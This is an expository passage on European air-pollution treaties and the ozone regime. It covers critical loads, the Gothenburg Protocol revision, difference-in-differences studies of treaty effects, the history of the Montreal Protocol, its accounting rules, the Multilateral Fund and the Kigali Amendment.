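The 1988 protocol introduced critical loads but still required every party to freeze its emissions. The 1994 protocol was the first to use critical loads to set national ceilings. Germany and the Nordic countries agreed to cut emissions to about 80 per cent below 1980 levels by 2000, while France and Britain had until 2010 to make similar cuts. Both 1998 protocols used older methods, such as bans and phase-outs, which were practical because substitutes were available.

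The Gothenburg Protocol applied the critical-load method to several pollutants and kinds of damage together. Nitrogen oxides contribute to acid rain, over-fertilisation and ozone, so a single cut can reduce all three. The protocol also requires the parties to keep commissioning "internationally optimized allocations of emission reductions" from models. Governments had thus written the whole calculation into a treaty twenty years after leaving even the size of the monitoring grid to be decided later. Some of the ceilings were modest, however. Full compliance would have cut Europe's sulphur emissions by at least 63 per cent from 1990 levels, but ammonia, which comes mostly from farming, by only 17 per cent. The European Commission was so dissatisfied that it did not sign. The European Union acceded in 2003, after adopting stricter ceilings of its own.

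The 1994 protocol also created an Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance with all the protocols. It cannot impose sanctions, and at most its recommendations lead the Executive Body to "express disappointment". Reporting under the nitrogen oxides protocol nevertheless rose from 82 per cent in 1998 to 99 per cent in 2003, and Byrne credits the committee's first review with a marked improvement. Most parties have kept within their limits, though some have struggled with nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and persistent pollutants.

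Participation is much weaker than compliance. The convention has 51 parties, but only 26 had ratified the Gothenburg Protocol by August 2014. Rich Western European countries have joined all or nearly all of the protocols. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified none of those drawn up after 1990, and Turkey has never accepted a limit on any pollutant. The 2012 amendments took seven years to enter into force, after an eighteenth ratification, and by then the 2020 deadline was only months away.

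### The Gothenburg revision in late 2026

In December 2023 the parties decided to revise the Gothenburg Protocol again. *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* (Spranger, 2026), by the chair of the main negotiating group, lists eight subjects, including new national commitments, further cuts in ammonia and soot, whether to cover methane, and easier terms for countries that have stayed out. Parties that want to use the models have agreed on calculations for 2040 from a 2015 baseline. The overall aim is to halve damage to health and ecosystems across the region, according to AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*.

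Modelling with GAINS suggests that this is largely possible. The *Chairs report as of 18th of May* (2026) from TFIAM, the task force that oversees the modelling, found that available techniques could halve deaths from fine particles and the risk to most ecosystems, though not to four types of grassland. In preliminary results, the benefits exceeded the costs in every scenario, although the analysis did not yet include some benefits, such as fewer deaths from ozone.

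Governments have been slower to accept the model's inputs. In December 2025 the Executive Body paused preparations for negotiating national commitments so that countries could check the modellers' forecasts of their emissions. The Netherlands, for example, expects to have fewer livestock, but the GAINS forecast assumes no reduction. If the Dutch are right, the model overestimates how much more they would have to do to reach a given ammonia ceiling. After almost fifty years of monitoring, governments still dispute figures when a limit depends on them.

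How strict the limits will be also depends on technical choices, such as holding the population constant in the main calculations. TFIAM found that allowing for population change would require stricter cuts to reach the same target, because Europe's population is ageing and older people are more vulnerable to polluted air. AirClim expects the simpler method, with a constant population, to give the European Union fairly modest commitments.

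The parties also disagree about which requirements should be binding. The protocol has both national ceilings and annexes with detailed standards for individual sources, such as power stations and vehicles. Britain wants the farming annex to be voluntary guidance. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026) contains statements from May 2026 in which the EU and its members argued for keeping some minimum standards so that the ceilings would not be "toothless or merely aspirational". They also accepted that the number of requirements is one of the main barriers to ratification. Spranger mentions a possible compromise in which countries outside the protocol would accept either the ceilings or the annexes as binding.

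Delegations were not due to start negotiating the national commitments until October 2026. The Executive Body is to meet in Geneva from 7 to 10 December to continue talks on all eight subjects. The EU supports extending the negotiations to 2028, and TFIAM expects them to last that long.

Most parties have at least agreed to consider commitments that go beyond their existing policies. But Byrne writes that in the 2012 round governments, facing austerity, weakened their commitments to match economic projections, and that the result did not go much further than business as usual.

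### Self-selection

UNECE reported in 2015 that the region's emissions of volatile organic compounds had fallen by half since 1990, and its emissions of nitrogen oxides by 40 per cent. These falls, like the larger one in sulphur dioxide, happened while the protocols were in force, but factories also closed, gas replaced coal, and cars became cleaner. Byrne cites scholars who think the 1985 sulphur target was met mainly through industrial decline and energy policies unrelated to the protocol.

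It is hard to separate these causes by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not, because countries tend to join when they already expect to comply. Suppose ten countries plan to replace coal with gas and ten do not. The first ten ratify a sulphur protocol because it will cost them nothing extra. A decade later, their emissions have fallen by 40 per cent, against 10 per cent in the other countries. The protocol appears to have caused the difference of 30 percentage points, but the first ten would have made the same cuts without it.

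In 1985, the Soviet Union accepted a smaller emissions cut than its planners already expected. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, name voluntary participation as a major obstacle to evaluating environmental treaties. They add that environmental data rarely cover enough years and that many things besides policy affect the environment.

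### Two statistical studies

Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, asked whether national self-interest could explain the emission cuts in 25 European countries. A 1994 version with the same title, by Murdoch (spelled "Morduch" on the cover) and Sandler, sets out the approach for 26 countries, using EMEP data for 1980 to 1990. In their model, a government cares about its citizens' consumption and about how much less pollution falls on them. That reduction is aᵢᵢqᵢ + Qᵢ, where qᵢ is the country's own cut, aᵢᵢ is the share of its emissions that lands on its own territory, and Qᵢ is the reduction in pollution arriving from abroad. When other countries cut more, Qᵢ rises, and the government can cut less itself.

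The sulphur data fitted this account reasonably well. Countries cut more when they were richer and politically freer. Those that had ratified the 1985 protocol engaged in free riding, making smaller voluntary cuts when others made larger ones. Most countries had already cut emissions by more than 30 per cent by the end of the 1980s.

The model did less well for nitrogen oxides. In 1980 power stations produced 47 per cent of the sulphur emissions, and a government can control a small number of power stations fairly easily. Vehicles and other mobile sources produced 54 per cent of the nitrogen oxides, so a cut depended on millions of drivers. Nitrogen oxides also travel farther, so a country gets less of the benefit from its own cuts.

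These results show that states' interests influenced how much they cut emissions, but not what would have happened without the sulphur protocol. In the model, the first 30 per cent cut in emissions after 1985 counts as required by the treaty and only further cuts count as voluntary, so the results cannot show whether governments would have made the first 30 per cent cut anyway.

Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, tested a protocol's effect more directly by studying the 1988 nitrogen oxides protocol with data from 25 European countries for 1980 to 1996. They counted the 18 countries that had ratified by the end of 1994 as participants. The other seven included Greece and Belgium, which ratified later.

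Their method, known as difference in differences, compares changes in emissions instead of levels:

effect = (change among participants) − (change among non-participants).

If participants' emissions fell by 3 per cent in a year and everyone else's by 1 per cent, the estimated effect would be about 2 per cent. Comparing changes in emissions removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as participants having cleaner industries from the start. The statistical model also allows for income, population and pollution from abroad. Bratberg and colleagues estimated that the protocol made emissions fall by about 2.4 per cent a year more than they otherwise would have. If that continued for eight years, emissions would be about 18 per cent lower than without the protocol.

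This result is notable because the protocol required only a freeze, and its parties complied less well than those of the 1985 sulphur protocol. Only 19 of the 25 parties to the freeze had reached the target at the time of the study. Compliance rates are therefore not a reliable sign of whether a treaty changed behaviour. The finding also contradicts most of the economic research that Bratberg and colleagues review, which concluded that such treaties mainly record what each state would do in its own interest.

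But the method only partly solves the problem of self-selection, because it assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the protocol. A government that had already decided to require catalytic converters in new cars would have found the protocol easy to ratify, and its emissions would have fallen faster anyway. The calculation would wrongly count that additional fall as an effect of the protocol. Bratberg and colleagues obtained similar results when they dated the effect from the protocol's entry into force instead of its signature. This makes the choice of year less of a concern, but it does not show that emissions in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

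### What such comparisons can miss

Defenders of the convention can reply that these tests miss some of its influence. If years of shared research and meetings changed what governments knew and wanted, a government might have planned its cuts because of the convention and ratified the protocol afterwards. A study that corrects for the government's earlier willingness to act would then remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

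The design of the nitrogen oxides study gives this reply some support. All seven non-participants had ratified the 1979 convention, so both groups had access to EMEP's data and could attend the same meetings. Bratberg and colleagues measured only what ratifying the protocol added, so their method could not detect a benefit that both groups gained equally from the convention. Missing that benefit would make the convention as a whole look less effective than it was, whereas self-selection would make the protocol look more effective.

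Byrne gives examples of how this wider influence may have worked. Technical seminars brought engineers, scientists and officials together, and demonstrations there helped new pollution controls spread by showing that they were workable and affordable. National reports gave the parties the comparable data they needed to use critical loads. The protocol on persistent pollutants also contributed to a global treaty in 2001, and the one on heavy metals influenced the 2013 convention on mercury.

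None of this proves that the convention changed what any government wanted. Nearly every European state belonged to it, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The best documented change of policy is West Germany's in 1982, where fear for the country's own forests seems to have mattered more than the shared measurements. The reply is a good reason not to treat the statistical estimates as a full account of the convention's influence, but it is weak evidence that the influence was large.

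Byrne reviewed the convention after 35 years and concluded that it had helped states to agree on contentious issues and reduce pollution, and that its institutions and use of science had become a model for later treaties. He also found it short of money, little known to the public and weak in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. He thought its overall effect was difficult to judge, because EU law and agreements between the United States and Canada dealt with many of the same problems.

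The overlap with EU law makes it especially hard to tell how much the protocols themselves cut emissions. The EU adopted some of its air pollution rules to carry out the protocols, then went beyond them, and it can take a member state to court for breaking those rules. The protocols may therefore have cut emissions partly by leading to stronger EU laws. Based on these studies, the protocols probably reduced nitrogen oxide emissions somewhat, while the fall in sulphur emissions was due more to changes in fuel and industry that many governments would have made anyway.

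## Ozone: from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987

Governments moved much faster on ozone than on sulphur, where the first limit came almost six years after the air pollution convention. They adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, just under 30 months later. The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. When the protocol was adopted, no government had a treaty duty to monitor the ozone layer, because the convention did not enter into force until September 1988. Scientists had not yet settled why the ozone layer thinned over Antarctica every spring.

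### The 1974 hypothesis and the first bans

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) barely react with anything near the ground, which made them safe and convenient for industry. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, puts the growth in demand for CFCs at 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975.

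Rowland, an American chemist, learned in 1972 that James Lovelock had detected one of these gases, CFC-11, in the air all the way from England to Antarctica. The atmosphere contained roughly as much of it as companies had ever made, so nothing near the ground seemed to be destroying it. Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina worked out what eventually would. The molecules drift about for decades until some reach a height of around 30 kilometres, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

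Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together they turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published the hypothesis in 1974. They calculated that emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually remove 10 per cent or more of the world's stratospheric ozone, and called for a worldwide ban.

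Sceptics asked whether a gas nearly five times as heavy as air could reach the stratosphere. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to sample the stratosphere and found CFC-11 in almost exactly the amounts Molina and Rowland had calculated. This confirmed that CFCs rose and broke down as predicted, but nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone.

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s. Sprays were the easiest use to give up, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants and many American customers had already stopped buying them. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (González and Zaelke, 2025) lists consumer boycotts among the causes of the ozone layer's recovery, along with science, policy and new technology. The European Community (EC) did less; in 1980 it capped its capacity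 to produce the two main CFCs and called for a 30 per cent cut in their use in sprays.

The scientific case then appeared to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated eventual ozone loss at about 16 per cent. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent.

### Vienna: research duties without a limit

In April 1980, the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) asked governments to reduce their use of the two main CFCs and not to expand production capacity. According to UNEP, the Council set up a working group in May 1981 to draft a global framework convention. Some governments wanted a protocol on CFCs to go with it.

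Governments could not agree on what the protocol should limit. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans in 1983, while the EC wanted a cap on production capacity, according to *ozone diplomacy* (2019), a student paper based on the account of Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. Each side had a sound objection to the other's plan. European factories had enough spare capacity to increase production for years under a cap, and a spray-can ban would have left every other use free to grow. Benedick later pointed out that each side was proposing what it had already done at home, so only the other side would have to change.

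The convention that governments adopted in March 1985 contained neither plan. Its research programme was much more detailed than its general duties. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) extends the research to the health and climate effects of ozone loss. An annex calls for a global observing system that combines satellites with ground stations, and for governments to calibrate their instruments against one another. It also lists substances thought capable of altering the ozone layer, including CFCs, carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour, in no order of priority.

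A second annex covers the exchange of information, including figures on production, capacity, use and trade. A limit would require these figures, but national laws on trade secrets take precedence over sharing them. A government could have carried out the whole programme without restricting how much CFC its companies produced.

The conference passed a separate resolution on the unfinished protocol. It asked UNEP to reconvene the negotiators, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and told the negotiators to take account of a new international scientific assessment. It also authorised a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". Japan objected that governments should wait for more scientific results before deciding whether to continue work on the protocol.

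### The ozone hole, May 1985

Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay disappeared every southern spring. The station had measured ozone since 1956. In the 1960s the October average was 300 to 320 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone about 3 millimetres thick at ground level. By 1984 it had fallen below 200.

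Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) suggested in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss and that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to it. They also criticised forecasts that indicated only small changes for at least another decade. Modellers had calculated these for a latitude of 30 degrees north, but others had treated them as global estimates. Jonathan Shanklin recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he at first thought the loss might be peculiar to Antarctica and only of scientific interest.

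NASA's satellites had also recorded the hole. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the agency's software flagged values below 180 units as suspect, contrary to the popular story that it discarded them. In 1984 NASA's team noticed that a great many readings for October 1983 had been flagged. They checked these against data from the South Pole ground station, which showed a normal 300 units because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The British figures would have resolved the discrepancy, but they were not public. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, also reported very low values in 1984, but few people noticed. At least three groups had therefore recorded the loss before May 1985, and better data sharing might have revealed it a year or so earlier, in time for the Vienna Convention.

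### Assessment, workshops and DuPont, 1985–1986

The scientific assessment mentioned in the Vienna resolution came out in 1986. About 150 scientists from several countries, led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, reported that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years, and that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce global ozone by about 9 per cent. Rowland's group measured a similar rise, with CFC-11 increasing by about 100 parts per trillion between 1971 and 1979 and by another 100 by 1987.

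Two workshops followed that year, in Rome in May and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September. Delegates in Rome could not agree on how fast demand for CFCs would grow. In Leesburg they compared ways of controlling demand, without having to defend official positions. According to a UNEP report on one of these meetings, makers of aerosols and foam, refrigeration experts and frozen-food companies also took part, and the participants unanimously elected Benedick chairman.

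American industry changed its position within weeks of Leesburg. In September 1986 its lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, accepted an international limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont, the world's largest producer, then said it would support a limit on worldwide emissions. Neither called for a phase-out. DuPont added that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

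The company had reason to expect rules at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. If American companies were going to face limits anyway, they would be better off if their European competitors faced them too. The Church Times suggests that fear of lawsuits also motivated the company, and mentions an EPA forecast that ozone loss would cause 40 million extra cases of skin cancer in the United States over 88 years, 800,000 of them fatal.

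### The final bargain, December 1986 to September 1987

Formal negotiations began in Geneva in December 1986. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The EC was willing to consider a freeze. In testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) names the EC as the main opponent of strong controls.

Pressure on the Europeans increased at the second session, in Vienna in February 1987. Members of Congress had introduced bills to cut American CFC use regardless of what other countries did, and to restrict imports from countries without similar controls. European exporters could therefore lose access to part of the American market even if the talks failed. *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, a timeline from the University of Oregon, lists these congressional threats among the events leading up to the protocol.

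In early April modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare forecasts for the proposed controls. Their models agreed fairly well, and all predicted serious ozone losses if governments controlled only the two main CFCs. At the third session, in Geneva at the end of the month, the EC accepted a 20 per cent cut after the freeze. Soon afterwards, some members of President Reagan's administration tried to reopen the American position, and it almost collapsed. The Senate voted 80 to 2 in June for a strong agreement, and Reagan confirmed the original position later that month.

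At the last round, in Montreal in September, governments agreed on a 50 per cent cut, which lay between the American and European figures and did not come from a scientific threshold. The EPA estimated that the world would need to cut emissions by about 85 per cent just to stop CFCs from accumulating in the atmosphere.

The remaining disputes were mostly about who would gain from the rules. The EC wanted its members to count as a single party so that they could move production around the common market. The final text let them combine their consumption but kept a separate production limit for each country. Another clause allowed countries to add production from factories already under construction to their 1986 baseline. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. Even so, at the parties' first meeting, the Soviet delegate asked for changes to make the protocol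 more flexible.

### What the negotiators knew about the hole

By 1987 nobody doubted that the ozone hole existed, but there were still three kinds of explanation for it. Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, winds might be carrying ozone-poor air up from below, or changes in solar activity might have increased the natural nitrogen compounds that also destroy ozone.

The evidence increasingly pointed to chlorine as the cause. In 1986 an expedition to McMurdo, the American base in Antarctica, detected unexpectedly high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) at the altitudes where ozone was missing. ClO forms when a chlorine atom reacts with an ozone molecule. That year, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds released the chlorine from more stable compounds. But the McMurdo team had measured ClO from the ground, and nobody had yet tracked ClO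 and ozone together inside the hole as the ozone disappeared.

A NASA research aircraft measured ClO and ozone over Antarctica in August and September 1987, flying from Punta Arenas in Chile at a height of about 18 kilometres. On 23 August it found high levels of ClO but almost no ozone loss, because the sun had only just returned after the winter. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone at that height had gone. Along the ragged edge of the hole, ozone fell wherever ClO rose, and vice versa. Neither rival explanation could easily account for that pattern.

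Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on the same day as the flight that did most to identify the cause of the ozone hole, so the flight cannot have influenced the terms. The expedition's scientists announced their first findings at the end of September, and a large review of ozone measurements followed in March 1988. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until after that review.

Benedick recalls that the negotiators deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions because its cause was unknown and the models could not reproduce it. The Protocol's preamble is consistent with his memory, since it calls the controls precautionary and does not mention Antarctica. Many popular accounts still treat the hole as a main cause of the agreement. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for instance, presents it as a catalyst together with the 1974 research. The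 hole probably made the public and politicians pay more attention, but the EC resisted significant cuts for nearly two years after the discovery, so alarm over Antarctica was not enough by itself to produce an agreement.

### The original limits

The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. All cuts were from 1986 levels. The dates below follow from the protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989.

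| Requirement | Most countries | Developing countries that qualified for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cut CFCs by 20 per cent | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| Cut CFCs by 50 per cent | July 1998 | July 2008 |
| Freeze halons | January 1992 | January 2002 |

The last CFC cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the consumption, decided against it. Governments that wanted to stop at a 20 per cent cut would have needed that majority. The parties also had to review all the limits in 1990, and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. They later used these reviews to tighten the limits considerably.

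### How the accounting works

Each party faces separate limits on production and consumption, both of which are easier to check than emissions. CFCs come from a small number of factories and cross borders in bulk, but a refrigerator may hold them for decades before they leak, and inspectors could not check every refrigerator.

For each group of substances, a country's consumption is

C = Σᵢ wᵢ(Pᵢ + Mᵢ − Xᵢ),

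where Pᵢ is the amount of substance i that it produces, Mᵢ the amount it imports and Xᵢ the amount it exports, all in tonnes. The weight wᵢ is the ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of how much ozone a tonne of the substance destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives a weight of 1.0 to CFC-12 and 0.8 to CFC-113, and as much as 10 to one of the halons.

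Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 and did not trade in either. Its production and its consumption both count as

100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes.

A 20 per cent cut lowers the limit to 112 weighted tonnes, so the country has to eliminate 28. It can give up 28 tonnes of CFC-12, 35 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mixture of the two. This mattered to Japan, whose electronics industry cleaned components with CFC-113 and had no ready replacement. A Japanese company could keep using the solvent if others in the country cut their use of CFC-12 by enough. Halons were in a separate group, so a country could not offset them against CFCs.

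If the same country exports 30 of its 100 tonnes of CFC-12, its production is still 140 but its consumption falls to 110, and the other 30 count towards the importing country's consumption. The EC had wanted to limit only production, but importing countries feared that European companies would then serve their own customers first and leave foreign buyers short. With a limit on consumption as well, an importing country could look for another supplier or start its own production, within its limits. Production could exceed the normal ceiling by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, or 15 per cent at the final stage, partly to supply developing countries.

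The formula counts CFCs imported in drums but not those inside imported refrigerators. A party may also subtract any CFCs it destroys by an approved method.

Governments agreed on the limits before they had complete figures for the baseline year. Each party had three months after joining to report its production and trade for 1986, and could send its "best possible estimates" if it lacked actual data. A resolution in Montreal called for experts to meet within six months to make national statistics comparable. Most of the reporting system came after the limits, although the companies already had records of their production.

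### The ban on trade with outsiders

A country that stayed out could have profited by taking over the production that others gave up. The protocol therefore required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. Within five years they were to decide whether they could extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as many electronics.

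From the start of 1993, developing countries that used the delay could not export controlled substances to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption. In the example above, if the 30 tonnes went to a non-party, the country's consumption would be counted as 140 tonnes instead of 110, and it would have to offset the extra 30 tonnes with cuts at home.

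A non-party could avoid the import bans if it submitted data and the parties found that it was keeping to the limits. This exception made it harder to call the bans disguised protectionism. As more countries joined, those that refused would lose more export markets.

### The delay for developing countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but many expected to need them for refrigeration. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay every limit by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. A country of 100 million people could use up to 30,000 weighted tonnes a year during the delay. Each country's later cuts would start from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

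Richer parties promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and financial help but did not name an amount. India attended the Montreal conference only as an observer. China took part but did not sign. Neither country joined until after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund.

### Why governments agreed

The political scientist Peter Haas credits the Montreal Protocol to an "epistemic community", a network of scientists and officials who understood the problem in the same way and wanted similar policies. Its members worked at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and UNEP, where they could put their views directly into negotiating positions. This helps explain why the United States asked for far more than its own spray ban had achieved. It explains Britain's position less well, because British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet their government was among the most reluctant in Europe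 to accept controls.

Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, places more weight on the 1986 assessment than on the scientists' influence over individual governments. For a decade, each side could choose a forecast that suited it. Once scientists from several countries had reviewed the evidence together, delegates could no longer easily argue that unlimited growth in CFCs was safe. The timing fits this explanation, since industry made concessions a few months after the assessment and Europe did so after the modellers' meeting in Würzburg. But the assessment did not specify how large a cut should be, and negotiators arrived at the 50 per cent figure by bargaining.

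Benedick emphasises diplomacy: the informal workshops, steady American pressure and the personal efforts of UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba. He was describing his own work and may overrate it. But he does not claim that diplomacy was enough. An article based on his 2001 lecture draws on an earlier piece in which he called science the "indispensable element" in the protocol.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone. He uses EPA estimates from 1988, which put the long-run benefits of unilateral cuts to Americans at about $1.4 trillion and the costs at about $21 billion. Most of the benefits would come from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the American threat to act alone was credible, and the trade ban gave other countries another reason to follow.

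James Murdoch and Todd Sandler go further, concluding that the protocol largely recorded what governments were willing to do voluntarily. They compared CFC emissions in 61 countries and found that many had cut them substantially between 1986 and 1989, before the first limits took effect. But governments signed the protocol in the middle of that period. A company that expected a freeze in 1989 had good reason to start cutting in 1988, so the protocol may have caused some of the early reductions.

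Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why the EC needed four years of persuasion, since Europeans get skin cancer too and substitutes would have cost them about as much as they cost Americans. European governments either did not believe the forecasts or gave more weight to their chemical exports. The joint assessment addressed the doubts about the forecasts, and the threat of American trade restrictions addressed the concern for exports. Together they probably best explain why Europe changed its position. West Germany's growing support for deep cuts and the end of Britain's EC presidency in December 1986 also helped.

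Monitoring contributed a good deal to this outcome, but national agencies had started it on their own, in some cases for other purposes, and the Vienna Convention added little to it before 1987. The 1985 conference did supply a schedule. Governments held the workshops, used the assessment and met in 1987, as the conference's resolution had asked, and Japan's wish to wait for more science did not delay them.

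## Ozone: how the limits were tightened and a hidden breach was found

The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by mid-1998, and gave developing countries ten years longer. Developed countries instead gave up almost all CFCs at the start of 1996, and developing countries followed in 2010. The parties achieved this by repeatedly tightening the limits as new assessments came in, and by paying for developing countries to convert their factories. To check compliance, they relied mainly on each government's reports of its own production. In 2018, American scientists found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, had risen again, although no country reported significant production.

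### From a partial cut to a phase-out

Three expert panels now advise the parties on their regular reviews of the limits: one on the science, one on the environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. Many members of the technology panel come from companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know which substitutes work.

The first panels reported in 1989, giving negotiators evidence that a CFC phase-out was necessary and feasible. The scientists concluded that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double during the next century even if every country kept to the 1987 limits. They also concluded that the Antarctic ozone hole would not close unless countries stopped emitting CFCs altogether. The technology experts thought the world could cut its CFC use by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

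In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. The adjusted text, reproduced in a Marine Mammal Commission treaty collection, also brought the 50 per cent cut forward to 1995. Two years later, in Copenhagen, the parties moved the final date to 1996, with exemptions for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

The table shows the main changes. Its dates are for developed countries.

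| Meeting | Adjustments to existing limits | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and most halons by 2000 | Add other CFCs and two chlorine solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Add methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, which are weaker substitutes for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | End most uses of methyl bromide by 2005 | Require licences for imports and exports |
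| Montreal, 2007 | End almost all use of HCFCs by 2020 | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Add HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs |

Methyl bromide shows how the two procedures work together. The Copenhagen Amendment only froze its use and bound only the governments that ratified it. Adjustments in 1995 and 1997 then turned the freeze into a phase-out without a second ratification. A government that accepted a mild limit on a new chemical therefore also accepted that other parties might tighten it later.

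### The vote on an adjustment

The voting rule has changed once. The 1987 text, available from the Ozone Secretariat, required the parties to try for consensus first. If they failed, a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting could adopt an adjustment, provided that this majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the largest consumers, the United States, Europe and Japan, much more influence than their votes alone would have given them.

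The 1990 *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* replaced the consumption test. The parties must still try for consensus, but as a last resort an adjustment now needs the votes of:

- two-thirds of all parties present and voting
- a majority of the developing countries present and voting
- a majority of the other parties present and voting.

"Developing countries" here means those that qualify for delayed limits under Article 5 of the protocol. Suppose 150 of them and 45 other parties vote. An adjustment needs at least 130 votes in total, including 76 from the first group and 23 from the second. If all 150 developing countries and 20 others supported it, it would still fail with 170 votes. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, but a single government can be outvoted, which gives its delegates a reason to compromise.

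### The Multilateral Fund

The parties also agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator maker would have spent $1 million on a new production line anyway, and a CFC-free line costs $1.4 million, the fund can cover the $400,000 difference. Developed countries contribute roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves the spending.

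The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had waited for the fund, so the money probably mattered more to them than further evidence about ozone. The fund later paid for factory closures too, and in 1999 it approved $150 million to close China's CFC plants.

The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, according to Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024). For 2027 to 2029, the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations in Kigali. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. This total is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate,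 though the Ozone Secretariat describes it as adequate.

### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had encouraged industry to use them in place of CFCs and HCFCs, and in October 2016 they amended the protocol to limit HFCs too. The limits weight each HFC by how much it warms the climate compared with carbon dioxide.

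Most developed countries had to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 10 per cent in 2019 and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have a slower timetable. Unlike the CFC phase-out, the schedule allows some use to continue indefinitely.

The amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had done so, allAfrica reported. The only African countries that had not were Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) found that almost all parties had met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026)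 cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Annual reports and the Russian case

Within nine months of the end of each year, each party must report how much of every controlled chemical it produced, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). The secretariat uses these figures to calculate the party's production and consumption, then compares the results with the party's limits.

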